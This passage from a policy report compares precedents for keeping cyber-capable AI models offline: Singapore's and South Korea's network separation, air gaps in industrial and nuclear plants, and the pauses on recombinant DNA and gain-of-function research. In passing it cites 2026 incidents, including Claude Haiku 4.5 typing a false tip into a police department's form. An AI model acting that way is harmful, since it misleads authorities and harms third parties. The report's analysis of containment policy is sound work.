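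The ban quickly caused problems in hospitals. In January 2019 the health minister, Gan Kim Yong, listed difficulties in emergency care, prescribing and appointment booking (the Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019)). Some hospitals had no stroke specialists and consulted the National Neuroscience Institute by internet video. The ban disrupted these consultations, and the government had to provide a dedicated line.

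The committee had recommended that healthcare minimise its exposure to the internet, which left room for some access. Gan proposed three tiers: some administrative staff would have no internet, most employees would use a separate device, and people who need the web and patient records together, such as a doctor looking up an obscure poison, might use a "virtual browser", which he planned to test. With this browser, a tightly controlled server opens the web page and sends the user only a picture of it, so that anything harmful stays on the server. OpenGov Asia later reported that public healthcare staff, including doctors and nurses, could use the virtual browser on their work computers, which otherwise remained cut off from the internet except in designated secure wireless zones.

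### A safer browser replaces most of the ban

The rest of the government made a similar change on 2 November 2020. Of 146,000 public servants, 108,000 moved to Secure Internet Surfing, which opens web content in an isolated container away from the work laptop (The Straits Times, *Most S'pore public servants will have secure Internet access*, 2020). They could upload files only to approved sites. Another 18,000, who handle classified information, kept the separate device, and the remaining 20,000 had never been under the rule.

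Separation had been fully in place for about three years. The government said it had adopted the ban because no mature product could make browsing safe, and GovTech calls it a "last-resort measure". That reason set a condition for lifting the ban, though a loose one, since the government itself decided when a product was mature.

Singapore's results since then are reassuring but hard to interpret. The government counted 201 data incidents in the year to March 2024, up from 182 the year before, and attributed the rise to greater use of data. According to MDDI's *Fifth Update on the Government's Personal Data Protection Efforts*, no incident had been serious in four years, a period that covers most of the time since the return to browsing. But these figures include every kind of data incident, and the government decides which ones count as serious.

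An AI developer could not copy this solution directly. A remote browser protects the laptop from the web, but an AI model using one could still do what Claude Haiku 4.5 did and type a false tip into a police department's form. The limits on uploads come closer to what a developer needs because they restrict outgoing data. They resemble the lists of approved sites that coding agents already use, and have the same weakness.

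### Why the two rules ended differently

Singapore was dealing with one employer and one engineering agency, so it could build a single replacement and move 108,000 people to it from a set date. South Korea's FSC regulates hundreds of competing firms with different systems and staff. It couldn't give them all the same replacement and didn't trust them all to build their own, so it exempted firms in groups, starting with large ones.

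Separation also created a competitive problem for South Korean firms. The rule should have been easier to bear because it bound every domestic bank, so none lost customers to a local rival that was exempt. But the FSC compared the industry with finance abroad and saw it falling behind. The gradual exemptions also make domestic competition less equal, because a bank still under the rule can now face a competitor using tools that it can't.

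Both governments kept the strictest separation where the information was most sensitive and the web was least needed. In Singapore that meant officials who handled classified papers. In South Korea the data centre clause still applies to firms without a waiver.

### Whether demand for AI was the cause

Singapore's government let most of its staff back online two years before ChatGPT existed, so demand for AI assistants cannot have caused the change. When that demand arrived, the government met much of it with its own tools. More than half of its 150,000 public officers use a government chatbot called Pair, and GovTech is developing an assistant with a register of the agents that officers run, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026). The assistant can stop agents from deleting files or emailing outsiders. Because the government had already made web access safer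 for its staff, it could add AI without reopening the argument over internet access.

In South Korea, AI at first added to pressure for changes that were already under way. Remote work and cloud software had led to exceptions to the rule before generative AI became popular, and the FSC's 2024 case for loosening it relied on cloud software as much as on chatbots. The rule would probably have kept weakening without chatbots.

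AI better explains the decision to replace the rule altogether. The FSC moved from the Mythos alarm in April 2026 to a waiver plan in May, and in July its chairman promised to move quickly to lift the rule fully for firms with strong AI and security skills, according to Financial News's *Lee Eok-won* (2026). Firms were already using more AI under the existing exceptions. They offered an average of 6.9 AI services each in 2026, up 24%, according to Lee Jin-sil's *금감원 "AI 보안 역량 갖춘 금융사, 망분리 전면 해제 검토"* (2026).

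Defence against AI attacks is the FSC's most prominent reason for loosening the rules, but it can't explain the whole plan. A permanent waiver for security tools, which the FSC had already promised, would achieve most of that aim. The FSC's May announcement also said that easing the rules slowly could hold back the industry's adoption of AI. The December plan includes AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, which is a new line of business. Fear of AI hackers made the loosening urgent and easier to defend in public, and the wish to sell and use AI made it much broader.

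## Air gaps in power plants and factories

South Korea's banks separated their networks because a regulator ordered it. Power plants and factories started with separate networks, and most lost the separation gradually, without anyone deciding to end it. Security specialists have long advised keeping the computers that run turbines and water pumps off the internet, and few plant managers would disagree. But following the advice costs money every working day, and in most industries no inspector checks whether plants do.

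### Why operators connected their control systems

An industrial control system measures something physical, such as the pressure in a pipe, and responds to it, for example by opening a valve. Small, rugged computers called controllers do most of this work. Until the 1990s they usually exchanged signals only with each other and with a control room, over cables inside the plant. This isolation was largely a by-product of the technology rather than a choice, since the plant had no internet connection available.

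Designers came to rely on air gaps anyway. Modbus, which dates from 1979, is still the most widely used communication standard for industrial sensors and machinery, and it has no built-in security. Any device that can reach a Modbus controller can read or change its data, according to *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a study for the security firm Bitsight. A secure version exists, but few sites use it, partly because industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years.

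Connecting these systems saved money. Managers could see on their office computers how much the plant was producing and order materials to match. A turbine's manufacturer could diagnose a fault from another country without flying an engineer out. Owners could run remote sites with fewer people. Suppose a water company has 40 pumping stations, and a technician needs 45 minutes to drive to each one and look it over. Visiting every station daily takes 30 hours of work a day, which occupies about four full-time employees. With a mobile modem at each station, one person can watch all 40 from a desk.

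### What government assessors found in 2011

On 25 May 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, testified under oath to a House subcommittee that his department had carried out hundreds of security assessments at private companies and had "in no case" found the network that ran the machinery separated from the company's office network. The assessors found an average of 11 direct connections between the two networks, and up to 250 in extreme cases (hearing transcript, House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

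A connection of this kind links the controller's network to one where people read email and browse the web, without putting the controller on the open internet. An intruder who tricks an accountant into opening an attachment can then look for a way across. McGurk described Aurora, a 2007 government experiment in which researchers used digital protective circuits to destroy large rotating equipment. Such machines can take years to repair or replace.

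Some of the links had trivial purposes. FedScoop quotes McGurk's example of a printer that both networks shared because the company "wanted to save time and money". People installing a printer are unlikely to think of it as ending an air gap. With 11 such decisions spread over years and departments, a manager could sincerely believe that the networks were separate.

McGurk's figures come from voluntary assessments, so the companies may not have been typical, and he didn't say how many of the connections had a firewall. But a biased sample would hardly explain why the assessors never found a separated network.

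### Counting exposed systems from outside

Some control systems are directly on the public internet, where outsiders can count them. Scanning firms send short messages to addresses across the internet, using the communication standards of industrial equipment, and record which addresses reply. Umbelino counted the different addresses that replied in any of 15 standards and found about 180,000 each month throughout 2025.

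The security company Censys counts hosts, meaning individual machines on the internet. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives an average of about 134,000 in early 2026, roughly 4% more than in 2024. An earlier Censys figure for 2024, reported in SecurityWeek's *ICS Security*, was higher because it counted services, and one machine can run several.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number |
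|---|---|---|---|
| Project SHINE, cited by FedScoop | Two-year study published in 2014 | Devices related to control systems | More than 2 million |
| Censys, cited by SecurityWeek | 2024 | Services | More than 145,000 |
| Censys | 2024 | Hosts | About 129,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses replying in a month | About 180,000 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts | About 134,000 |

These counts can be too high. A pump's modem may get a new address during the month and appear twice, and some of the machines are decoys that researchers set up to attract hackers. Many others are not in power plants. Modbus and a system called Niagara, which manages heating and lighting in commercial buildings, account for about half of Umbelino's total. But the scans miss every controller that an intruder could reach only through an office network, the kind of connection McGurk described.

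Because the methods differ, comparisons are useful mainly within one series. Censys found a small rise over about two years. Umbelino found that exposure on the 13 standards he had tracked since 2024 peaked in January 2025 and then stayed around 170,000. Neither series suggests that owners are isolating their systems again.

Europe is a partial exception. Its share of Censys's total fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, and France, Italy and Belgium accounted for most of the decline. Censys mentions the EU's newer cybersecurity rules as a possible cause but says its data can't establish a cause.

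On 30 July 2026 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that attackers were breaking into exposed controllers at water utilities. The attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and altered the controllers' internet addresses, which knocked the devices off the network. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand for long periods and tell customers to boil their water. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported incidents in at least seven states.

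Finding exposed equipment is easier than warning its owners. About 70% of the hosts Censys found were on consumer and mobile networks, where public records list the phone company, not the utility. CISA warned that suppliers and contractors sometimes install modems that aren't in any inventory, so an owner may not know that a pump is online.

American water utilities had no legal duty to keep their controllers offline. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October, after three states and two trade associations challenged it in court.

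### The nuclear industry's licence and cybersecurity rule

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear reactor in the United States. *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (10 CFR 73.54), a 2009 rule, requires licence holders to give "high assurance" that they have protected the computers and networks involved in safety, security and emergency preparedness from cyberattacks. Each company identifies the equipment that needs protection and submits a plan to the NRC for approval. NRC inspectors then visit to check that the company follows the plan.

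The rule sets the level of protection and lets the company choose the method, so it does not require an air gap, but isolation is the usual choice for the most important systems. The NRC states that plants isolate the computers that run the reactor and its safety systems from outside communications. Plants do this with either an air gap or hardware that separates the control system from office computers, according to *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.

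Breaking the rule can cost a company far more than following it. The NRC can impose fines, suspend a licence or order a plant to shut down. A one-gigawatt reactor produces about 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At $40 per megawatt-hour, its owner would lose nearly $1m in sales for every day it stood idle, about as much as the largest fine for a violation of California's SB 53.

### How a one-way data link works

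Nuclear companies also want live plant data in their offices, where engineers use it to spot wear in pumps and plan repairs. They usually send it through a one-way link, or data diode, which lets data out of the protected network but not in.

The simplest kind is a fibre-optic cable with a light source at the plant end and a light detector at the office end. The office end has nothing that could send light back, so no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow. On an ordinary network, the receiver confirms each batch of data, so a small computer on the plant side supplies those confirmations itself and sends the readings across. Another computer on the office side assembles the readings into a copy that staff can search. The plant side can't detect whether data goes missing on the way, so it may send everything more than once.

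The NRC set out how to arrange such links in draft guidance in 2022, which it finalised the next year. Its model has five levels of security. Data may travel only outwards, from level 4, which holds the safety systems, to level 3, and from level 3 to level 2. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, similarly describes sending readings one way from the equipment that runs a plant to a separate area for maintenance and diagnosis.

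A one-way link out of the plant gives the company most of the value of a connection, but not remote control. An engineer at headquarters can see that a pump has failed but can't restart it. Software updates can't come in through the link either, so staff have to carry them in after checking them for known malware and tampering.

The main remaining danger comes from what people carry into the plant. Stuxnet, malware that travelled on portable media and damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian uranium plant, showed that an air gap lowers risk but does not remove it. The NRC's guidance warns that a data diode alone is not enough, because an attacker can also use a supplier, a wireless device or a person inside the plant. It advises companies to protect a stand-alone computer as carefully as a connected one.

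An AI developer would need the link to point the other way, because it worries about what a model sends out. A one-way link into a training cluster could keep an offline copy of the web up to date without letting the model send anything back through it. But the developer also wants to get the trained model and the records of its behaviour out of the cluster, so a one-way link could protect only one of the cluster's connections.

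### How well nuclear separation has held

The industry's separation was not always reliable. In January 2003 the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the company's firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down. In 2015 researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, studied nuclear plants around the world and concluded that hackers could find ways across their air gaps, according to FCW's *Do air gaps protect nuke power plant systems?* (2015). The researchers found that some plants had remote connections their operators did not know about.

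Separation appears to have worked better in the United States since the 2009 rule. In 2017 Russian government hackers broke into the business network of the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. American prosecutors later said the computers involved had no direct connection to control equipment.

Inspectors still find many faults. They recorded 339 failures to meet cybersecurity requirements between January 2022 and September 2025, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 41 findings from 26 cybersecurity inspections in 2025, the most of any security subject. But of the 61 security findings on all subjects at power plants that year, 59 were of very low significance.

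A finding can concern any of the 147 measures in the industry's standard plan, such as training or record-keeping, so it doesn't necessarily mean that someone connected a reactor to the internet. The NRC keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell how many findings involved a connection. Some companies told the auditors that the guidance is unclear and that inspectors interpret it differently. The auditors agreed that the guidance is unclear but judged the inspection programme "fundamentally robust".

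Unlike McGurk's companies, nuclear operators have someone checking for connections like the shared printer. They also had less reason to create such connections. A large reactor needs hundreds of people on site whether or not its controls are online, so remote operation would save little, and the one-way link already gives managers the data they want.

### Pressure to relax the nuclear rule

The industry has tried to reduce the cost of complying with the rule. Companies have identified thousands of digital devices at each reactor that the rule requires them to protect, and the Nuclear Energy Institute says most have nothing to do with radiological safety. The institute petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule in June 2014, and the NRC (2021) refused seven years later. The refusal shows that the regulator could resist pressure over cost, but not how it would have handled a request to connect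 reactor controls to the internet, because the institute wasn't asking for that.

Since then the government itself has pushed for cheaper regulation. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens. From 2026 the NRC will inspect each plant's cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, which cuts inspections from 27 a year to 19. Each team will have one outside specialist instead of two. The NRC has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, and eight of them have less than a year's experience.

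In June 2026 the NRC proposed wider changes to its security rules, including those on cybersecurity. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) lists two of the aims as reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" and maintaining protection against credible threats. A draft guide from the same month, NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), explains how plants of the existing type could follow a newer rule, 10 CFR 73.110, instead of the 2009 one. The NRC wrote the newer rule for a wider range of reactor designs.

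Sandia National Laboratories (2026) contrasts today's reactors, which rely heavily on physical isolation, with a future approach that would rely more on software boundaries and would permit wireless and remote operation. This is partly because of staffing. Small reactors produce less electricity to sell per employee, so their designers gain more from running a plant with few people. NRC's *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, a set of staff slides, notes that autonomous systems could reduce staffing costs and that remote access could "jeopardize" the present design, which protects a perimeter. The staff are studying an alternative called zero trust, in which the network checks every user and device instead of trusting whatever is inside the perimeter.

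So the nuclear industry may now be able to make the same saving that led water companies to install modems. A regulator will at least have to approve the change, and operators will have to show that the new protection is adequate before relying on it.

### Disconnecting infrastructure instead of AI

Some people would rather take the targets offline than the AI models. In *The Galactica option*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) argues that most things, from home refrigerators to electricity substations, never needed to be online. The title apparently refers to the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which an old warship survives because its computers are not networked. Sloan thinks an air gap makes a system about 1,000 times more secure, but that number is a guess, and he accepts that somebody can still carry in a USB stick.

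Isolating power plants and factories from the internet has advantages over a moratorium on connecting AI. An isolated substation is harder for every attacker to reach, including a person using an open-weight model that no developer can recall. Isolation needs no agreement among AI companies and takes little from their sales. The owner who pays for it also gets much of the benefit, whereas an AI developer that stays offline mostly protects other people.

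Air gaps would not have prevented the AI incidents of 2026. Hugging Face, the Australian health database and the Philadelphia police tip form were all online because people needed to reach them. Singapore's hospitals had similar trouble when the government cut their computers off from the internet. Disconnection works much better for machinery that a few people operate from one place than for services that the public uses.

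Owners of machinery would also have to keep it disconnected, and McGurk's testimony suggests that they won't do so for long on advice alone. Censys found more than 40,000 exposed hosts in the United States. Persuading or inspecting their owners would be far more work than watching the few companies that train frontier models. Many of the sites are pump houses and remote wells where a mobile connection may be the only practical one. A small utility that removed it would again have to hire people to check the sites in person.

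A cheaper first step would be to put those modems behind a private network with a proper login. The controllers would still be connected, but a stranger scanning the internet could no longer reach them directly. Full isolation makes more sense at large power stations and chemical plants, which have staff on site day and night and can afford one-way links. Governments would probably have to require isolation and send inspectors, as the NRC does.

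Demand for AI in industry will make isolation harder to keep. Umbelino notes that many newer controllers can send data straight to cloud services, and the NRC's staff report growing interest in AI among nuclear companies. A one-way link out of the plant can meet part of this demand, because an outside model can use the readings to predict when a bearing will fail. But for that model to slow the turbine as well, it needs a connection into the plant.

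## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Nuclear operators keep reactor controls offline partly because a regulator can close their plants, but biologists have halted risky experiments with no licence at stake. In 1974 molecular biologists asked one another to put off certain genetic experiments, and the field complied. In 2014 the American government stopped paying for experiments that could make some dangerous viruses worse. Safety rules replaced both halts, and the scientists behind the October 2026 letter want the disconnection of AI models to end the same way.

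### The letter of July 1974

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a simple way to make it. A researcher starts with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. One enzyme cuts the ring, another seals a foreign gene into the gap, and bacteria take up the ring and copy the gene along with it. Most laboratories used the bacterium E. coli, which Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* describes as perhaps the best-understood species in the world. But E. coli also lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if a person swallowed a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus.

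Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria but dropped the idea when colleagues objected. Two years later he learned that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. He gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and they decided to ask for a temporary halt.

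In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have joined DNA from animal tumour viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The halt was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and settled some of the open questions. The group also asked for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they had few data and were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

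Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. The claim is still believable, because few laboratories could do the work and the people who supplied plasmids knew who was asking for them. A scientist also gains little from an experiment without publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the breach. An AI company, however, can profit from a model it secretly trained on the live web without publishing how it did so.

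Researchers also gave up little by observing the halt. It did not cover most recombinant DNA experiments, and anyone whose experiment was deferred knew that rivals were waiting too.

### Asilomar and graded containment

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and reporters present. The lawyers warned that an injured technician or neighbour could sue a scientist and the university, which worried many people in the room.

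The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Nearly everyone supported this, but James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to end the moratorium without new rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, turned the principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

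The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. P1 required careful work in an ordinary laboratory. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure lower than the corridor's, so that air leaked in rather than out. P4 required airlocks, filtered exhaust and a change of clothes, as in laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses.

Biological containment, the newer idea, meant using strains of E. coli that could not live outside the laboratory. The middle of its three grades required a strain and plasmid so weak that no more than one in 100 million bacteria would keep the foreign DNA alive in natural conditions. Scientists could use stronger containment of one kind to make up for weaker containment of the other. For example, they could copy random fragments of monkey DNA at P3 with the most disabled bacteria, or at P4 with somewhat hardier ones.

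No suitable strain existed when the meeting ended. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent about a year making one that needed nutrients not available in the gut, and many experiments had to wait until it was ready. NIH also prohibited some experiments outright, including releasing recombinant organisms into the environment.

### Companies outside the rules

The guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money, and they still do; NIH (2026) describes them as a condition of its grants. Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, had co-founded Genentech two months before the guidelines came out. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills that would have covered private laboratories, but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Britain required everyone to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work from 1978, so the United States could have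 covered private laboratories too but chose not to.

In early 1977, during the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a UCSF team used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The public learned about it months later from an article by the journalist Nicholas Wade in *Science*. NIH could punish university researchers by withdrawing their grants, but it could not do this to companies. It withdrew some of Martin Cline's grants after he tried gene therapy on patients abroad in 1980 without approval from his university, the University of California, Los Angeles.

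In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because copying the human insulin gene required P4 containment. Genentech and its academic partners made human insulin first by building the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines hardly restricted. They broke no rule, and the people who wrote the guidelines had considered their method less dangerous, so this may have been a good result.

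Producing insulin for sale meant growing more than ten litres of recombinant bacteria, which the guidelines told NIH-funded laboratories not to do without special approval. Companies could have ignored this limit, but most said they would comply, and from 1980 NIH ran a voluntary review for them that protected trade secrets. Eli Lilly, which manufactured Genentech's insulin, asked for approval although no federal law required it.

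Companies that did not depend on NIH funding still had reasons to follow its guidelines. They feared lawsuits and new laws, and they worked closely with universities that did depend on NIH. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also required every laboratory within its limits to follow the guidelines, whoever funded the work. Biogen set up there a few years later, so the binding rule evidently did not drive the industry away. Compliance also became easier every year as NIH relaxed the guidelines. By 1982, when American regulators approved recombinant insulin for sale, most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice.

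### The argument over Asilomar's success

Asilomar's wider meaning "remains controversial", to adapt the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Defenders of the conference can point out that the pause led to rules, that nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and that the guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years. NIH proposed a replacement only in August 2026. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover ordinary disease-causing organisms as well as engineered ones.

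They can also say that evidence justified the loosening. NIH scientists ran the kind of test the 1974 letter had asked for. In a P4 laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into E. coli and then exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

The historian Susan Wright has disputed this favourable account, arguing that the organisers narrowed the discussion to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and who should control genetic engineering. She also thought that pressure from industry and fear of losing ground to other countries played a large part in dismantling the controls. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist, compared the organisers to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. Watson, by contrast, came to regret the moratorium because he believed scientists had frightened the public over nothing.

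Evidence and commercial interest both favoured looser rules after 1978, so we can't tell from this episode what would have happened if the mouse experiments had gone badly just as Genentech was raising money. The episode is better evidence about the pause itself, which nobody had a commercial reason to break. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged that the techniques had no practical application yet.

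Berg doubted that the method would work later in a technology's life. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen to give it a new ability, such as spreading more easily between people. Its supporters hope to prevent pandemics by learning which mutations to look for in wild viruses and how to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

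In 2011 two teams produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. The outcry led flu researchers to announce a voluntary halt in January 2012. Akst recalled in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that they intended the halt to last 60 days, but it lasted a year.

In the summer of 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were exposed to anthrax that colleagues had failed to kill, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox at the National Institutes of Health. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but the Department of Health and Human Services said the accidents had made it reconsider the risks of that work.

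On 17 October the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The Congressional Research Service noted at the time that the halt would end when the government adopted a new policy. Existing grants continued, but NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* encouraged grant holders to stop voluntarily, and those hoping to renew their grants had reason to take this seriously. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the ferret studies, told NPR (2014) that he would pause transmission experiments the government had already approved, and warned that continued halts would slow work on vaccines.

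NIH first identified 18 projects, and the number rose to 21. According to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*, NIH later let ten continue, leaving eight influenza projects and three on MERS paused. It had released almost half of the projects one at a time while the pause stayed formally in force. This looks like erosion, though there was a good case for many of the exemptions, since some of the stopped work concerned better vaccines for seasonal flu.

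The pause lasted 38 months, until NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017 (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The health department published a review system known as P3CO the same day. Under P3CO, an expert panel would weigh the safety, benefits and ethics of any proposal to make or use a pathogen that scientists had enhanced and that was likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent. Adopting the system was the condition for ending the pause, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). The paused projects then had to pass the new review, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

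The exit condition was clear, and the government met it after more than three years, when officials finished a document. But the condition did not require any laboratory to become safer.

### What the review system missed

The P3CO panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported critics' complaints that the panel worked largely in secret and ignored research that the American government did not fund. In October 2022, a Boston University team described a coronavirus that combined the original strain with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. An NIH official said the team should have told the agency beforehand, and that she had learned of the experiments from the press. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself.

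Even when NIH funded the research, it relied on its grantees to report. In 2016 it let EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that shared its grant with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, continue a coronavirus project during the pause. One condition was that EcoHealth immediately report any engineered virus that grew much faster than its parent. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with an engineered virus became sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. The viruses were too distantly related to the virus that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. In January 2025, long after the experiment, the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

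A broader policy came out in May 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules for over a decade, gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). It still covered only federally funded research. In an article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts said they wanted Congress to extend it to everyone.

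### The suspension that began in May 2025

On 5 May 2025, one day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for another policy. Officials had 120 days to write it, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but took 441.

NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. In June NIH told researchers it would terminate projects in certain countries, suspend the rest, and accept no requests for exceptions. By July it had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged 172 more for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended.

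Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be cured with antibiotics, so it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic. Officials had also halted antibody studies that did not use pathogens directly, according to a *Science* article that Huxiu published in Chinese. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) sent NIH a protest letter on behalf of 40 organisations.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026 and turns the pause into a ban. Federal agencies may not fund work that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes if the result could do serious harm to society. These outcomes include making an organism spread more easily, helping it evade a vaccine, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A single independent body must review work that might move towards one of these outcomes before an agency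 can fund it.

Enforcement is stricter than before. Researchers must attest in writing whether their proposal falls under the rule, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals said to fall outside it. Anyone who finds an experiment producing a forbidden result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of new life-science grants for a violation. An AI regulator could adopt much of this by requiring a company's executives to sign a statement of which model runs had internet access, then auditing a random share of the runs.

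The government admits that it needs a new law to stop privately funded work. Meanwhile, it requires universities with federal life-science grants to report their privately funded gain-of-function projects too. A company that takes no federal money gets only "strong encouragement" to follow the rules and a warning that ignoring them could affect its chances of future contracts.

Lipsitch thought the wording was so vague that the rules could end up too lax or too strict, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. An ASM official told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe laboratories instead of risking a ban on useful work. By drafting the limits badly, the government had lost the support of some people who had wanted limits for years. The AI scientists could lose supporters the same way, because they have not defined a "cyber-capable" model.

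The older suspension, meanwhile, had not ended. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end once agencies have published guidance and set up the review body. The guidance was due in mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes updated to the middle of that month, still told institutions to watch for it.

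| Pause | What stopped | Condition for ending it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Two types of experiment, voluntarily | Some evaluation of the hazards | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the NIH guidelines |
| H5N1 bird flu, January 2012 | Experiments on transmission, voluntarily | A planned 60 days of discussion | 1 year |
| Gain-of-function, October 2014 | New federal funding; 21 projects, 10 later exempted | A new government policy | 38 months |
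| Gain-of-function, May 2025 | Federal funding; more than 40 awards | Guidance and a review body | At least 18 months |

### How far the comparison with AI goes

NIH could stop most of this research by withholding funding. No public agency has comparable leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, which get their money from customers and investors.

The two cases differ less in the number of participants than they seem to. Only a few companies train frontier models, probably fewer than the number of laboratories that could do recombinant DNA work in 1974. Those laboratories also competed fiercely, but for credit, which a scientist could still win after waiting seven months. A company that waits that long may lose customers who have signed contracts with its competitors.

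The financial stakes in recombinant DNA arose after the pause, and gain-of-function research has hardly had any. Neither case shows a pause holding against an established business that depends on the banned activity. Internet-connected AI is already such a business, so by Berg's reasoning it is late to start a moratorium.

Supporters of the October 2026 letter can reasonably reply that they want models offline only until shared containment standards exist. Biologists did much the same in 1975 and 1976, and their graded standard outlasted the moratorium by decades. It survived the arrival of industry, and even companies it did not bind found it tolerable, partly because it allowed most work to go ahead and required expensive precautions for only a few experiments.

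An AI version might let an ordinary commercial agent book hotels under monitoring, limit a new model in training to an offline copy of the web, and require hacking tests with safeguards removed to run on machines with no outside connection. Most of the revenue comes from commercial agents, so companies would have much less reason to fight this standard than a ban on every connection. The letter similarly proposes giving more predictable models more freedom.

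The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. NIH could require that no more than one bacterium in 100 million carry its new DNA outside the lab, and Curtiss could count the survivors. Nobody can yet put a similar number on the chance that an AI model will attack a stranger's server. A laboratory strain of E. coli in 1980 was also much like one in 1975, so evidence accumulated, whereas developers release new AI models every few months and tests of the old ones may not apply. The new evidence reassured biologists, while the AI incidents of 2026 have so far increased concern.

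An international body would also need to work unusually fast. NIH had money, staff and authority over its grantees, but still took 16 months to turn the Asilomar agreement into guidelines. Governments have not yet founded the international body, so even if it matched NIH's pace, companies would have to keep cyber-capable models offline for at least 16 months.

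## American export controls on encryption

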